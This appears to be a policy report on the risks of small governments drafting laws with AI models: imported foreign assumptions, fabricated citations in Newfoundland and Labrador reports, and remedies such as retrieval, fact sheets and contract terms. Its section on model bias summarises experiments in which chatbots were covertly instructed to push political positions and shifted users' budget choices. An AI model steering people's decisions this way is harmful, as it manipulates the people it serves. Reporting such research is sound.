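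In May 2026, the Maldives Prosecutor General's Office assessed its own readiness for AI. Staff willingness to adopt AI scored 81 out of 100, the highest score in the assessment, while confidence that guidance on responsible use existed scored 52. Thian (*How the Maldives' Prosecutor General wrote its AI policy*, 2026) reports that the office launched an AI strategy three months later and wants to raise the lower score to at least 75. High-risk uses now need written approval from the Prosecutor General, Abbas Shareef. Prosecutors who use AI-assisted work in court will have to identify the tool and version, the relevant prompts or processing, and how people reviewed the work.

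The scores measure attitudes in one prosecution service, where no AI system was yet used on live cases. They are not evidence that Maldivian officials draft policy with chatbots. However, ministry staff who are equally keen and equally short of guidance would probably use AI informally in the way UNDP describes.

### How a wrong premise could become law

Suppose an official receives the first draft of the imaginary island's merger law, which refers to a competition tribunal the island doesn't have. For the mistake to become law, the official has to accept the draft, every other specialist has to miss the problem, and parliament has to pass the bill. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

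*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of recommendations for policymakers, warns that models' errors can be difficult to detect because the text around them is confident and plausible. US congressional staff told Politico that Congress's drafting lawyers now spend more time correcting AI-generated drafts than they would need to write the text from scratch, according to a summary in *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (Staunstrup, 2026). These are staff impressions, and the lawyers did find the errors. But Congress employs specialists for this work, while the official on the island may be handling the merger bill alongside five other files.

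There is good testimony that small governments lack drafters and analysts, but no study appears to have measured how many errors a lone official misses. A simple calculation suggests why numbers matter. If each reviewer independently catches a share *c* of the wrong premises, the share that survives *n* reviewers is

surviving share = (1 − c)ⁿ

If each reviewer catches half of the wrong premises, 50% survive one reviewer but only about 6% survive four. The 6% figure holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Four officials who all expect a merger law to have a tribunal would be little more likely than a single official to question its inclusion.

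A ministry without a second specialist may hire a consultant. If the consultant uses the same model as the ministry, the tribunal could appear in both documents, and the official might take the agreement as confirmation. A case in Newfoundland and Labrador shows that consultants use AI, but nobody appears to have documented a ministry and its consultant making the same mistake because they used the same model. Choosing a different model might not help much, since most models in the homelessness study usually made the same first choice.

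In Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, a serious human, not AI, error got through the final stages of lawmaking. Parliament meant to lower the tax on all remote gambling from 6% to 4% in steps, but the law it passed taxed only "skill games", so online casinos owed no gambling tax for 2026. This cost an estimated €2 million a month.

Tanel Tein, a leading lawmaker on the bill, told ERR News that a comment from the finance ministry had introduced the wrong words in September (*Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*). A correction removed them in November, but the version for the second reading brought them back, and parliament approved it. The finance minister blamed parliament and said the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval. modparl's *From Slip-Up to Solution*, by contrast, lists ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members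 and the president's office among those who had scrutinised the bill. Both accounts could be true if all these people saw the bill but nobody carried out the normal formal review.

The gambling mistake was noticed because it cost the government money. A mistaken premise in a law that nobody applies could go unnoticed for years, and Daley says that passing laws without enforcing them is a weakness across the Commonwealth. It is plausible that a foreign assumption in a model's draft could end up in a small jurisdiction's enacted law, but no published case appears to trace this happening.

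### Fabricated citations in Newfoundland and Labrador

The clearest documented failures come from two policy reports in Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province of roughly 550,000 people that runs its own schools and hospitals. In August 2025, the province released the Education Accord, a ten-year plan with 110 "calls to transformation" (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). Two education professors had led the work, which took 18 months and cost $755,000. In September, Radio-Canada reported that the 418-page document cited at least 15 sources that did not exist. One was a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly from Canada's National Film Board (CBC, quoted in Price, *Canada*, 2025).

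The government removed the report from its website. Its education minister at the time said the false citations had never affected the recommendations. The two professors said they did not know where the errors had entered and could "only assume that it happened with government". After an election brought in a new government, the education department called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and hired an outside firm to check every reference. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reads the department's statement as a hint that officials were at fault. The professors and the government could not agree on who had added the citations, which suggests weak control over the document.

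The Independent, a local news site, then found at least four nonexistent citations in a ten-year staffing plan for the health service. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the 523-page plan for nearly $1.6 million. One invented article supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province and from overseas, an important choice for a staffing plan. Deloitte told CTV News (*NL government pledges strict review on AI use*) that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. The firm said correcting them would not change its findings.

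Both Canadian cases show that officials, paid experts and a global consulting firm can let AI errors into a major government document, and that outsiders may be the ones to find them. Neither case establishes that a model assumed American or mainland Canadian institutions. Inventing a source, such as the film, is a different fault from importing a foreign assumption, such as an American merger threshold that is real but applies in another country.

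Imported assumptions should be harder to catch than fabricated citations. A reporter can search for a journal article and find that it doesn't exist, but the same check on a foreign statute would confirm that the statute exists, that it says what the draft claims and that its section number is correct. Only someone who knows the province's own law would see that the statute does not apply there. The "human verification" promised by the new government would therefore need to cover a document's premises as well as its references.

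### How a model's bias affects people's choices

Review also depends on officials keeping their own judgement while they work with a model. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant played a city mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed their budget to a chatbot, discussed it for at least three messages and submitted a final version.

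The chatbot was GPT-3.5-turbo. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed it to favour liberal positions for some and conservative positions for others, while a control group used a neutral version. Participants moved their budgets towards their chatbot's bias, even when that bias contradicted their own party. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in each area's share of the budget among participants whose politics opposed their chatbot's.

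| Participants | Chatbot's bias | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The last figure for Republicans could be due to chance. The others are large for conversations that averaged only five exchanges, since a government that moved 5% of its budget from education to another area would have to close schools.

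Only 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they changed their budgets about as much as the people who missed it. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed slightly less affected. Fisher and colleagues treat both comparisons as tentative because the groups were small and people were not randomly assigned to them.

The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but they emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested emphasis alone. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with GPT-4-turbo, which gave everyone the same facts but framed them in terms of different values. On average, participants' preferences again moved in the direction of the framing.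 However, a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, with some becoming more extreme. The result supports Fisher and colleagues' main finding but suggests that people resist framings that offend their values. It is also less reliable, because 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish or did not exchange enough messages to count.

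Warning people about a model's bias may work better than leaving them to notice it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which researchers randomly gave some Americans a message about possible political bias before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The experiment found that people who believed the model was biased were harder to persuade. This does not necessarily contradict Fisher and colleagues, whose participants had to work out the bias for themselves during the conversation.

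None of these experiments involved officials, small jurisdictions or assumptions about institutions, and the two that measured budget choices used models that are now old. An official in Dominica is unlikely to believe a chatbot that implies the country has its own central bank. The results are more relevant where the official has no firm view, such as how large a fine should be or whether a regulator needs separate legal and economic teams. A foreign assumption on such questions would not conflict with anyone's politics, so officials might not show the resistance that Wise and colleagues observed. This is an inference that an experiment with civil servants could test.

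### The case for using models anyway

The fair comparison is between a model's draft and what the government would otherwise have. Barbados cannot pass the laws it wants because it has too few drafters. A ministry in that position might wait a year or more for a drafter, while the old law stays in force, or it might copy a foreign statute. Like a model's draft, a copied statute may rely on a tribunal the country lacks or set an unsuitable threshold. A model's first draft could be better than either option, even with several mistakes, provided that somebody corrects them.

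Whether it saves time depends on the checking:

time to prompt + time to check + time to correct < time to write without AI

The congressional lawyers complain that the left side has become the larger one. In a more encouraging British example, the government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about water regulation into themes in around two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. This was far faster than reading everything, but the checking still took about 11 times as long as the sorting. Errors also matter less in sorting comments than in drafting, since misplacing one response among 50,000 hardly matters, while one wrong word exempted Estonia's online casinos from tax.

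Models may be better suited to comparing laws than to writing them. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates gathering, organising and comparing knowledge from legislative judgment, which he reserves for democratically authorised bodies. Daley's drafters already do the comparative research by hand when ministries have not done it. A model could summarise in minutes how ten jurisdictions handle merger appeals, and the drafter could then adapt a real statute, with the court decisions on it still available as a guide. But choosing which jurisdictions to compare also takes judgment, and if the official leaves that choice to the model, all ten could be large.

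Models can also review what people write. After the casino mistake became news, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, asked Claude and Gemini to check the existing law and the amendment for inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately. Ilves then spent three or four hours building a website that checks every bill submitted to parliament. The prime minister shared it within two hours of its launch, and officials told Ilves they had used it to correct mistakes in other bills.

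This is impressive for an afternoon's work, but a single known error is not much of a test. Ilves already knew that the law contained a mistake, and a proper trial would include sound bills to count false alarms. He told modparl that some of the tool's "high risk" warnings were very pedantic. The tool also checks only the bill, not the rest of Estonian law. It can detect that a clause taxes skill games but omits games of chance, but it could miss a clause that sends appeals to a nonexistent tribunal, because that clause may be consistent with the rest of the bill and finding the mistake requires information about the country's courts.

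Regular use of models may also weaken the skills of the people who check the drafts. *The CRAFT principles* warns that policymakers who leave analysis and drafting to models may lose those skills, both individually and as institutions. A large drafting office can keep some staff in practice, but in an office of two, a few years of correcting machine-written drafts could leave nobody who has written a complex bill unaided. This risk comes at a time when Barbados is trying to persuade young lawyers to learn drafting.

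### Whether small states' laws would become more alike

If dozens of small governments draft with the same few models, their laws could become more similar. Models gave nearly uniform investment advice for 21 countries, and they agreed on homelessness policy. Both findings suggest this could happen, but neither concerns statutes. No published study appears to have compared small states' laws before and after officials began using chatbots.

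Small states already borrow many of the same laws, often for good reasons. Similar rules let neighbouring countries share regulators and learn from one another's court decisions. The eight governments that use the Eastern Caribbean dollar might benefit if a model made their credit union rules more similar.

The main harm would be shared mistakes. If a popular model puts the same loophole into 20 countries' laws, a company that finds it can exploit it in all 20, rather than in the one country whose drafter overlooked it, and none of the 20 governments can find a better version in the others' laws. Governments might also stop producing unusual local solutions that others could learn from, such as Guernsey's combined regulator.

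Laws drafted with models may differ too much for a court in one country to rely on another's decisions. Models can give widely different answers to identical requests, and their default countries can change with the wording of a prompt. Twenty governments might therefore receive laws that share a general structure and the assumption that a specialist tribunal exists, but have different deadlines, definitions and penalties. If the governments had all copied one English act, their courts could at least have drawn on the same English case law.

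## Ways to correct the default, and the evidence for each

Correcting a large-country assumption can take a few words in a prompt or cost millions of dollars, and the more expensive remedies are not always better. If the model assumed the wrong country, naming the right one may be enough. If the relevant statute was missing from its training text, someone has to supply it. If a draft assigns work to a mergers division that doesn't exist, supplying the statutes may not help, because laws rarely specify how many people a ministry employs.

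### Naming the place

An easy correction is to name the jurisdiction in the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues found that this brought out local knowledge already in the models, and in the homelessness study it moved models' choices closer to those of a Johannesburg expert. A ministry can also put the name in a chatbot's standing instructions, so that it still applies when an official later asks about "the usual notice period" without naming the jurisdiction.

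Naming the jurisdiction in a prompt cannot give the model a rule it never learned. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law covers a given subject. Every question named either the European Union's GDPR or Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The models gave the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time, but the right Saudi article only 7% to 40% of the time. They cited a wrong article in 60% to 77% of the Saudi answers. Asking in Arabic made no consistent difference. These were not leading models, and usage limits cut one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 55 answers. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million people, so a small population is not the only reason a law may be poorly covered.

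Some software automatically passes the user's location to the model. In October 2026, Chen and Koudas sent 300 English questions to small ChatGPT and Gemini models with web search (*Location, Location, Generation*, 2026). When the software declared a city outside the United States, 77% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about topics such as prices and laws cited a source from that country. When no location was declared, ChatGPT answered as if the user were in the United States. Gemini ignored the declared location and used the country of the internet connection.

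An official in Dominica whose office connects through a data centre in Miami could therefore get American results from Gemini, even with the location set correctly. Naming the country in the question is probably safer, though none of the 300 questions named one. The experiment also measured the number of local sources but not the accuracy of the answers, and its least populous country was Ireland, with more than five million people.

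### Asking for the place or stating the assumption

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when a question depends on it. If it has to answer first, it should compare a few jurisdictions briefly or say at the start which one it assumed. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome and that long comparisons are hard to read. They have not yet tested whether either remedy helps users.

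Models can ask for a missing location when a question obviously depends on it. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT, when given no location, responded to 63% of questions such as "best plumber near me" by asking for a ZIP code or city. The phrase "merger notification thresholds" doesn't show that the answer depends on where the user is, so an official can add an instruction to ask. Officials should also avoid demanding a single answer, which made American defaults much more common in the jurisdiction audit.

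Stating which country a draft assumes helps only with the choice of country. A draft correctly labelled "for Dominica" may still send appeals to a tribunal that Dominica does not have.

### A page of local facts

To correct institutional assumptions, an official can attach a page of facts about the government, listing its population, budget, currency, courts, available staff and shared regional bodies. For Dominica, the official would note that the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank runs monetary policy and that ECTEL advises on telecommunications but mostly cannot issue orders. Each fact should have a date, since one resignation can halve a small office's staff.

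The following prompts are an illustration, using the imaginary island from the merger-law example.

**Before:**

> Draft a merger control law with filing thresholds, deadlines and an appeal procedure.

**After:**

> Draft a merger control law for our island, which has 100,000 people and a GDP of $1.5 billion. The four officials who will apply it also regulate electricity and telephones. Two judges hear all major civil cases. We have no competition tribunal and no money for a new agency. Two supermarket chains each sell about 40% of groceries. If a local fact you need is missing, write "TO CHECK" instead of using a foreign figure. After the draft, list the facts about the island that each clause depends on, and name any foreign law you adapted.

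The second prompt should keep the model from relying on a tribunal and mergers division that do not exist. It may also make the model less likely to use the American filing threshold, but it does not supply the right one. It also cannot establish whether a neighbouring authority would help with investigations, and the revised law depended on that help.

No published experiment appears to have tested a fact sheet like this for a small jurisdiction. The model may repeat the facts without using them, as happened with the investment advice for 21 countries. An official can check for this by changing one fact and requesting the draft again several times. If the staffing figure changes from four officials to 400 and the deadlines and procedures stay the same, the figure probably had no effect on them.

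### Retrieval from local statutes

A retrieval system divides a country's laws into passages and searches for those that best match a question. Keyword retrieval looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Dense retrieval converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can match "sacking" with "termination of employment".

Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right passage or because the model misuses it. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) isolated the second problem by giving the models the right passages. They wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about six Bangladeshi acts, half in Bangla and half in English, and tested six small models. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it with the options in each of four different orders, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely. The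 table shows the percentage correct. The last two columns are for versions with extra training on Bangladeshi law.

| Model | No law supplied | Five sections, none the right one | Five sections, including the right one | Extra training, no law supplied | Extra training, right section included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 69.1 | 91.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 84.7 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
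| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3 | 64.0 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 52.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 44.9 | 41.8 |

Supplying the right section of law raised accuracy by 15 to 19 points in five of the six original models. Most of the gain came from that section rather than from having more legal text in the prompt. The result comes from Bangladesh, which has about 170 million people, but it should carry over to small jurisdictions because a model can read a supplied section even if it was rare in the training data.

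*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests retrieval on the law of Luxembourg, a country of fewer than 700,000 people. Several models with retrieval answered 168 questions in French about the country's civil code. The researchers compared each statement in the answers with a reference answer. With GPT-5 and keyword retrieval, 66% of the statements matched the reference answer, 32% were supported only by the retrieved passages, and 1% were supported by neither.

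The middle group is hard to interpret. Das and colleagues attribute these statements to models misreading or overgeneralising relevant passages, but some may be accurate details that the reference answer left out. The system also searched only one code, which is easier than searching every act and regulation. Since no model answered without retrieval, the experiment does not show how much retrieval helped.

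Neither keyword retrieval nor dense retrieval did better in every study. Keyword retrieval found more of the needed Luxembourg law. On Supreme Court decisions in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026), it ranked the right text first 91% of the time, against 75% for the best dense method. But all six original models in Mahadi and colleagues' experiment did better with dense retrieval on Bangladesh's bar examination in Bangla. A government should try both methods on its own laws before choosing a system.

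Commercial products vary even more. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would score 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers corrected mistakes in the official answer key, but they did not adjust the commercial tools' scores in the same way.

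STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage. This could matter a great deal in Commonwealth countries, where a separate interpretation act often defines terms used throughout the statute book. If a system retrieves a clause without those definitions, the model may lack the context to interpret it correctly.

### What retrieval leaves uncorrected

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval tends to replace invented citations with real documents that are outdated or incomplete. Alrajeh adds that a collection has to record amendments and distinguish statutes from the regulations made under them. When asked which article of the Saudi law set a deadline that appears only in its regulations, models wrongly cited an article of the law in six of nine answers.

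Even a perfect collection would describe only the law. An act may say that a commission must decide within 30 days, although the government has never appointed any commissioners. A model given the act could reasonably treat the commission as working and draft more duties for it.

Retrieval works better for finding out what the law is than for deciding how to change it, because a local statute may itself have been copied from elsewhere and fit poorly. Jersey's regulator wants to replace the island's 2010 merger rules, but a retrieval system would present them as the authoritative local answer. To propose something better, the model would also need the regulator's criticism, records of past cases and examples from other small places.

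### Checking the finished draft

Reviewers can apply the premise checklist and fit score to any finished draft. With the illustrative prompt, the model starts the list of premises, but someone with local knowledge has to look for any it left out.

Software can do part of the work by looking up every cited section in the official text. Alrajeh argues that this would catch nearly all the wrong citations in the Saudi test at negligible cost. The model's stated confidence can't replace this check, because models reported at least 80% confidence in 91% of their fabricated citations. Readers would also have trouble spotting wrong citations, since 40% of those in the Saudi test, on questions with a real answer, were within three articles of the right one.

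Software is much less reliable at judging whether a statement contradicts the law. Das and colleagues tested an automated checker on statements about Luxembourg's civil code, including 24 that a legal expert had marked as contradicting it. The checker found a third of those 24, and about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may do better, but a ministry should test them before relying on them.

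Human reviewers miss things too. STARA found self-employment programmes or laws in five states that US government lawyers had left out of their survey. The best approach is probably to have software check citations while people spend their time on staffing, courts and whether the policy would work.

### Further training on local law

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions about one country's statutes. It could teach a model local terms and the usual format of a bill. But when parliament changes the amount of a fine, developers have to retrain a model that learned the old amount, whereas they only have to give a retrieval system the new text.

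Mahadi and colleagues trained their six models on up to 1,728 reviewed examples and then measured whether the models made better use of supplied law:

Extra benefit = (trained with law − trained without law) − (original with law − original without law)

For Qwen3.5-0.8B, this is (71.8 − 52.0) − (57.3 − 38.7), or 1.2 points. Training improved the model's accuracy considerably, but it helped nearly as much when the model had no law to read. The researchers detected no increase in reliance on the relevant section across the six models. The weakest models improved most, while Gemma and the largest Qwen model lost accuracy.

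A careless test can greatly exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. On 398 bar examination items, one trained model appeared to gain 50 points when the scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format, but only 3 points when the researchers read the model's preferred option directly. The training had mostly taught the model how to format its answers. A government that pays for a fine-tuned model should therefore ask how the supplier scored it.

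Developers could also label the original training text by country. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained small models on news articles, with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. It then tested them on questions whose answers differ between two countries, and supplied the country separately. The larger model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs when trained with labels and 21.4% when trained without them. Labelling helped a little, but it cannot make up for missing text, and only a company that trains models from scratch can do it.

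### Buying or building a model

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a framework for governments choosing between these options in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. They warn that general-purpose models may default to the assumptions of dominant jurisdictions and give answers that are misleading or unlawful elsewhere. The table applies their main options to this problem.

| Option | What the government pays for | Likely effect on foreign defaults |
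|---|---|---|
| Buy access over the internet | Each request | The developer sets the defaults, and a new version may change them |
| Buy a private copy | A licence or reserved computing capacity | The same defaults remain, but they change less unexpectedly |
| Add retrieval to a purchased model | Requests and a maintained collection of laws | Local text can correct a default where the collection covers the subject |
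| Adapt an open model | Examples, computing and engineers | Training may shift the defaults but needs regular updates |
| Train from scratch | Everything above on a much larger scale | The government chooses the training text, but most of it will still be foreign |

Switzerland's Apertus, a public model trained from scratch, used about 6 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 hours. At $2 an hour, roughly the rate implied by reported costs for other models, training from scratch would cost about $12 million and adaptation about $150,000. For a jurisdiction of 100,000 people, that is about $120 per person to train from scratch or $1.50 to adapt an existing model, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

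A national model built from scratch might still reflect foreign assumptions. Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a small state's entire statute book came to 15 million tokens, it would be one millionth of a training set that size. Developers could repeat the local text many times, but most of what the model learned about government would still come from other countries.

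Jamaica, one of the Commonwealth's larger small states, has a private local product called OpenJM. Its founder, Anu El, says it cost about US$2.5 million and customises publicly available AI technology for Jamaican users, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules* (2026). These are a vendor's claims, but El acknowledges the shortage of local data: "Whatever Google finds is what OpenJM will find." Keeping data in Jamaica may be valuable for privacy, but it does not give OpenJM access to statutes that are not online.

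Money and plentiful local text do not guarantee success either. New York City closed a legal chatbot that had cost more than $600,000 after the chatbot gave unreliable advice. Lu and colleagues suggest that a reliable commercial model with controlled retrieval may be safer in such cases. This seems the best starting point for most small governments, since they can keep the collection of laws used for retrieval if they later change models. Under the framework, governments should decide in advance what would make them reconsider their choice, such as a price rise or a major improvement in open models.

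Several governments could also share a model. Thailand and Indonesia helped build datasets and train versions of SEA-LION, which led to more localised variants. A similar project would be more useful where models handle local languages poorly. English-speaking Caribbean states would gain less, because the main gap there is in models' knowledge of local law and institutions.

### Pooling laws and reviewers

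The Pacific already has a shared legal collection, the Pacific Islands Legal Information Institute (PacLII), which covers 20 jurisdictions, from Papua New Guinea to Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. It depends entirely on donations. Its *Funding Support* page lists core grants of 1.2 million Australian dollars from Australia and £450,000 from the United Kingdom for the three years to June 2027. Spread evenly, that is about A$20,000 and £7,500 per jurisdiction each year. Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu also contribute annually.

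The two core grants total less than the reported cost of OpenJM, but they pay for a public collection, not an AI system. They expire in about seven months, although Australia may extend its support for two years. Capacity is already a problem, since PacLII has suspended direct access to its database of Pacific treaties. A model that relied on the collection could miss the regional agreements that small states use to share powers.

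Someone also has to put the law into usable form. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS) in London describes PacLII's 2024 consolidation of Samoan legislation as unofficial, so a drafter would need to check it against the official text and later amendments. The Solomon Star reports that Australia has supplied Solomon Islands with scanners for court judgments and supported training on uploading the judgments. Scanning old judgments is slow, but a retrieval system can't find them until it is done.

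A legal collection can add an AI search tool later, as Canada's did. *Canadian Legal Information Institute unveils AI-powered search assistant CanLII Search+* (So, 2026) reports that the country's national legal information institute launched an assistant that accepts everyday language. A Pacific version would have to keep jurisdictions separate. Otherwise, a question about notice periods in Samoa might bring up a similarly worded act from Tonga, replacing an American assumption with a Tongan one.

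Governments can also share reviewers. Five governments that each need a competition specialist for ten weeks a year could jointly employ one full time. That person would see the same mistake in several countries' drafts and be less likely than a local specialist to know the companies involved. Each government would still need an official to confirm local facts, because an outsider may not know that a tribunal exists in law but does not operate. Pooling therefore suits technical review and software maintenance, while each government would consolidate its own statutes and maintain its own fact sheet.

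### What a contract could require

Lu and colleagues advise governments that buy models to negotiate legal disclaimers and limits on the subjects a system may handle. A disclaimer mainly assigns responsibility, however, and does nothing to improve a draft. The failures described above suggest some more practical terms:

- Before the government pays, the supplier passes a test on local law and institutions. Local lawyers write the questions and keep them secret until then.
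- The system asks for the jurisdiction when it is missing, or states which one it assumed.
- Every legal citation links to the official text and shows the date of the version used.
- The supplier gives notice before changing the model, and the government can repeat the test and leave if the results get worse.
- Consultants disclose how they used AI and provide a list of their draft's premises.

Repeat testing matters because major developers often replace or retire model versions within months to about a year. Jamaica has no AI-specific procurement rules, according to UNESCO findings reported by the Jamaica Gleaner, but a ministry could write terms like these into an individual contract.

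Getting a large company to accept them may be harder. The government of a jurisdiction with 70,000 people is a tiny customer, and a supplier can decline the contract. Contracts between governments and AI companies are also often confidential, so a small state may not know what others have obtained. Buying jointly would give the eight Eastern Caribbean currency union governments more leverage and let one team run the tests, though each government would have to supply the questions about its own law.
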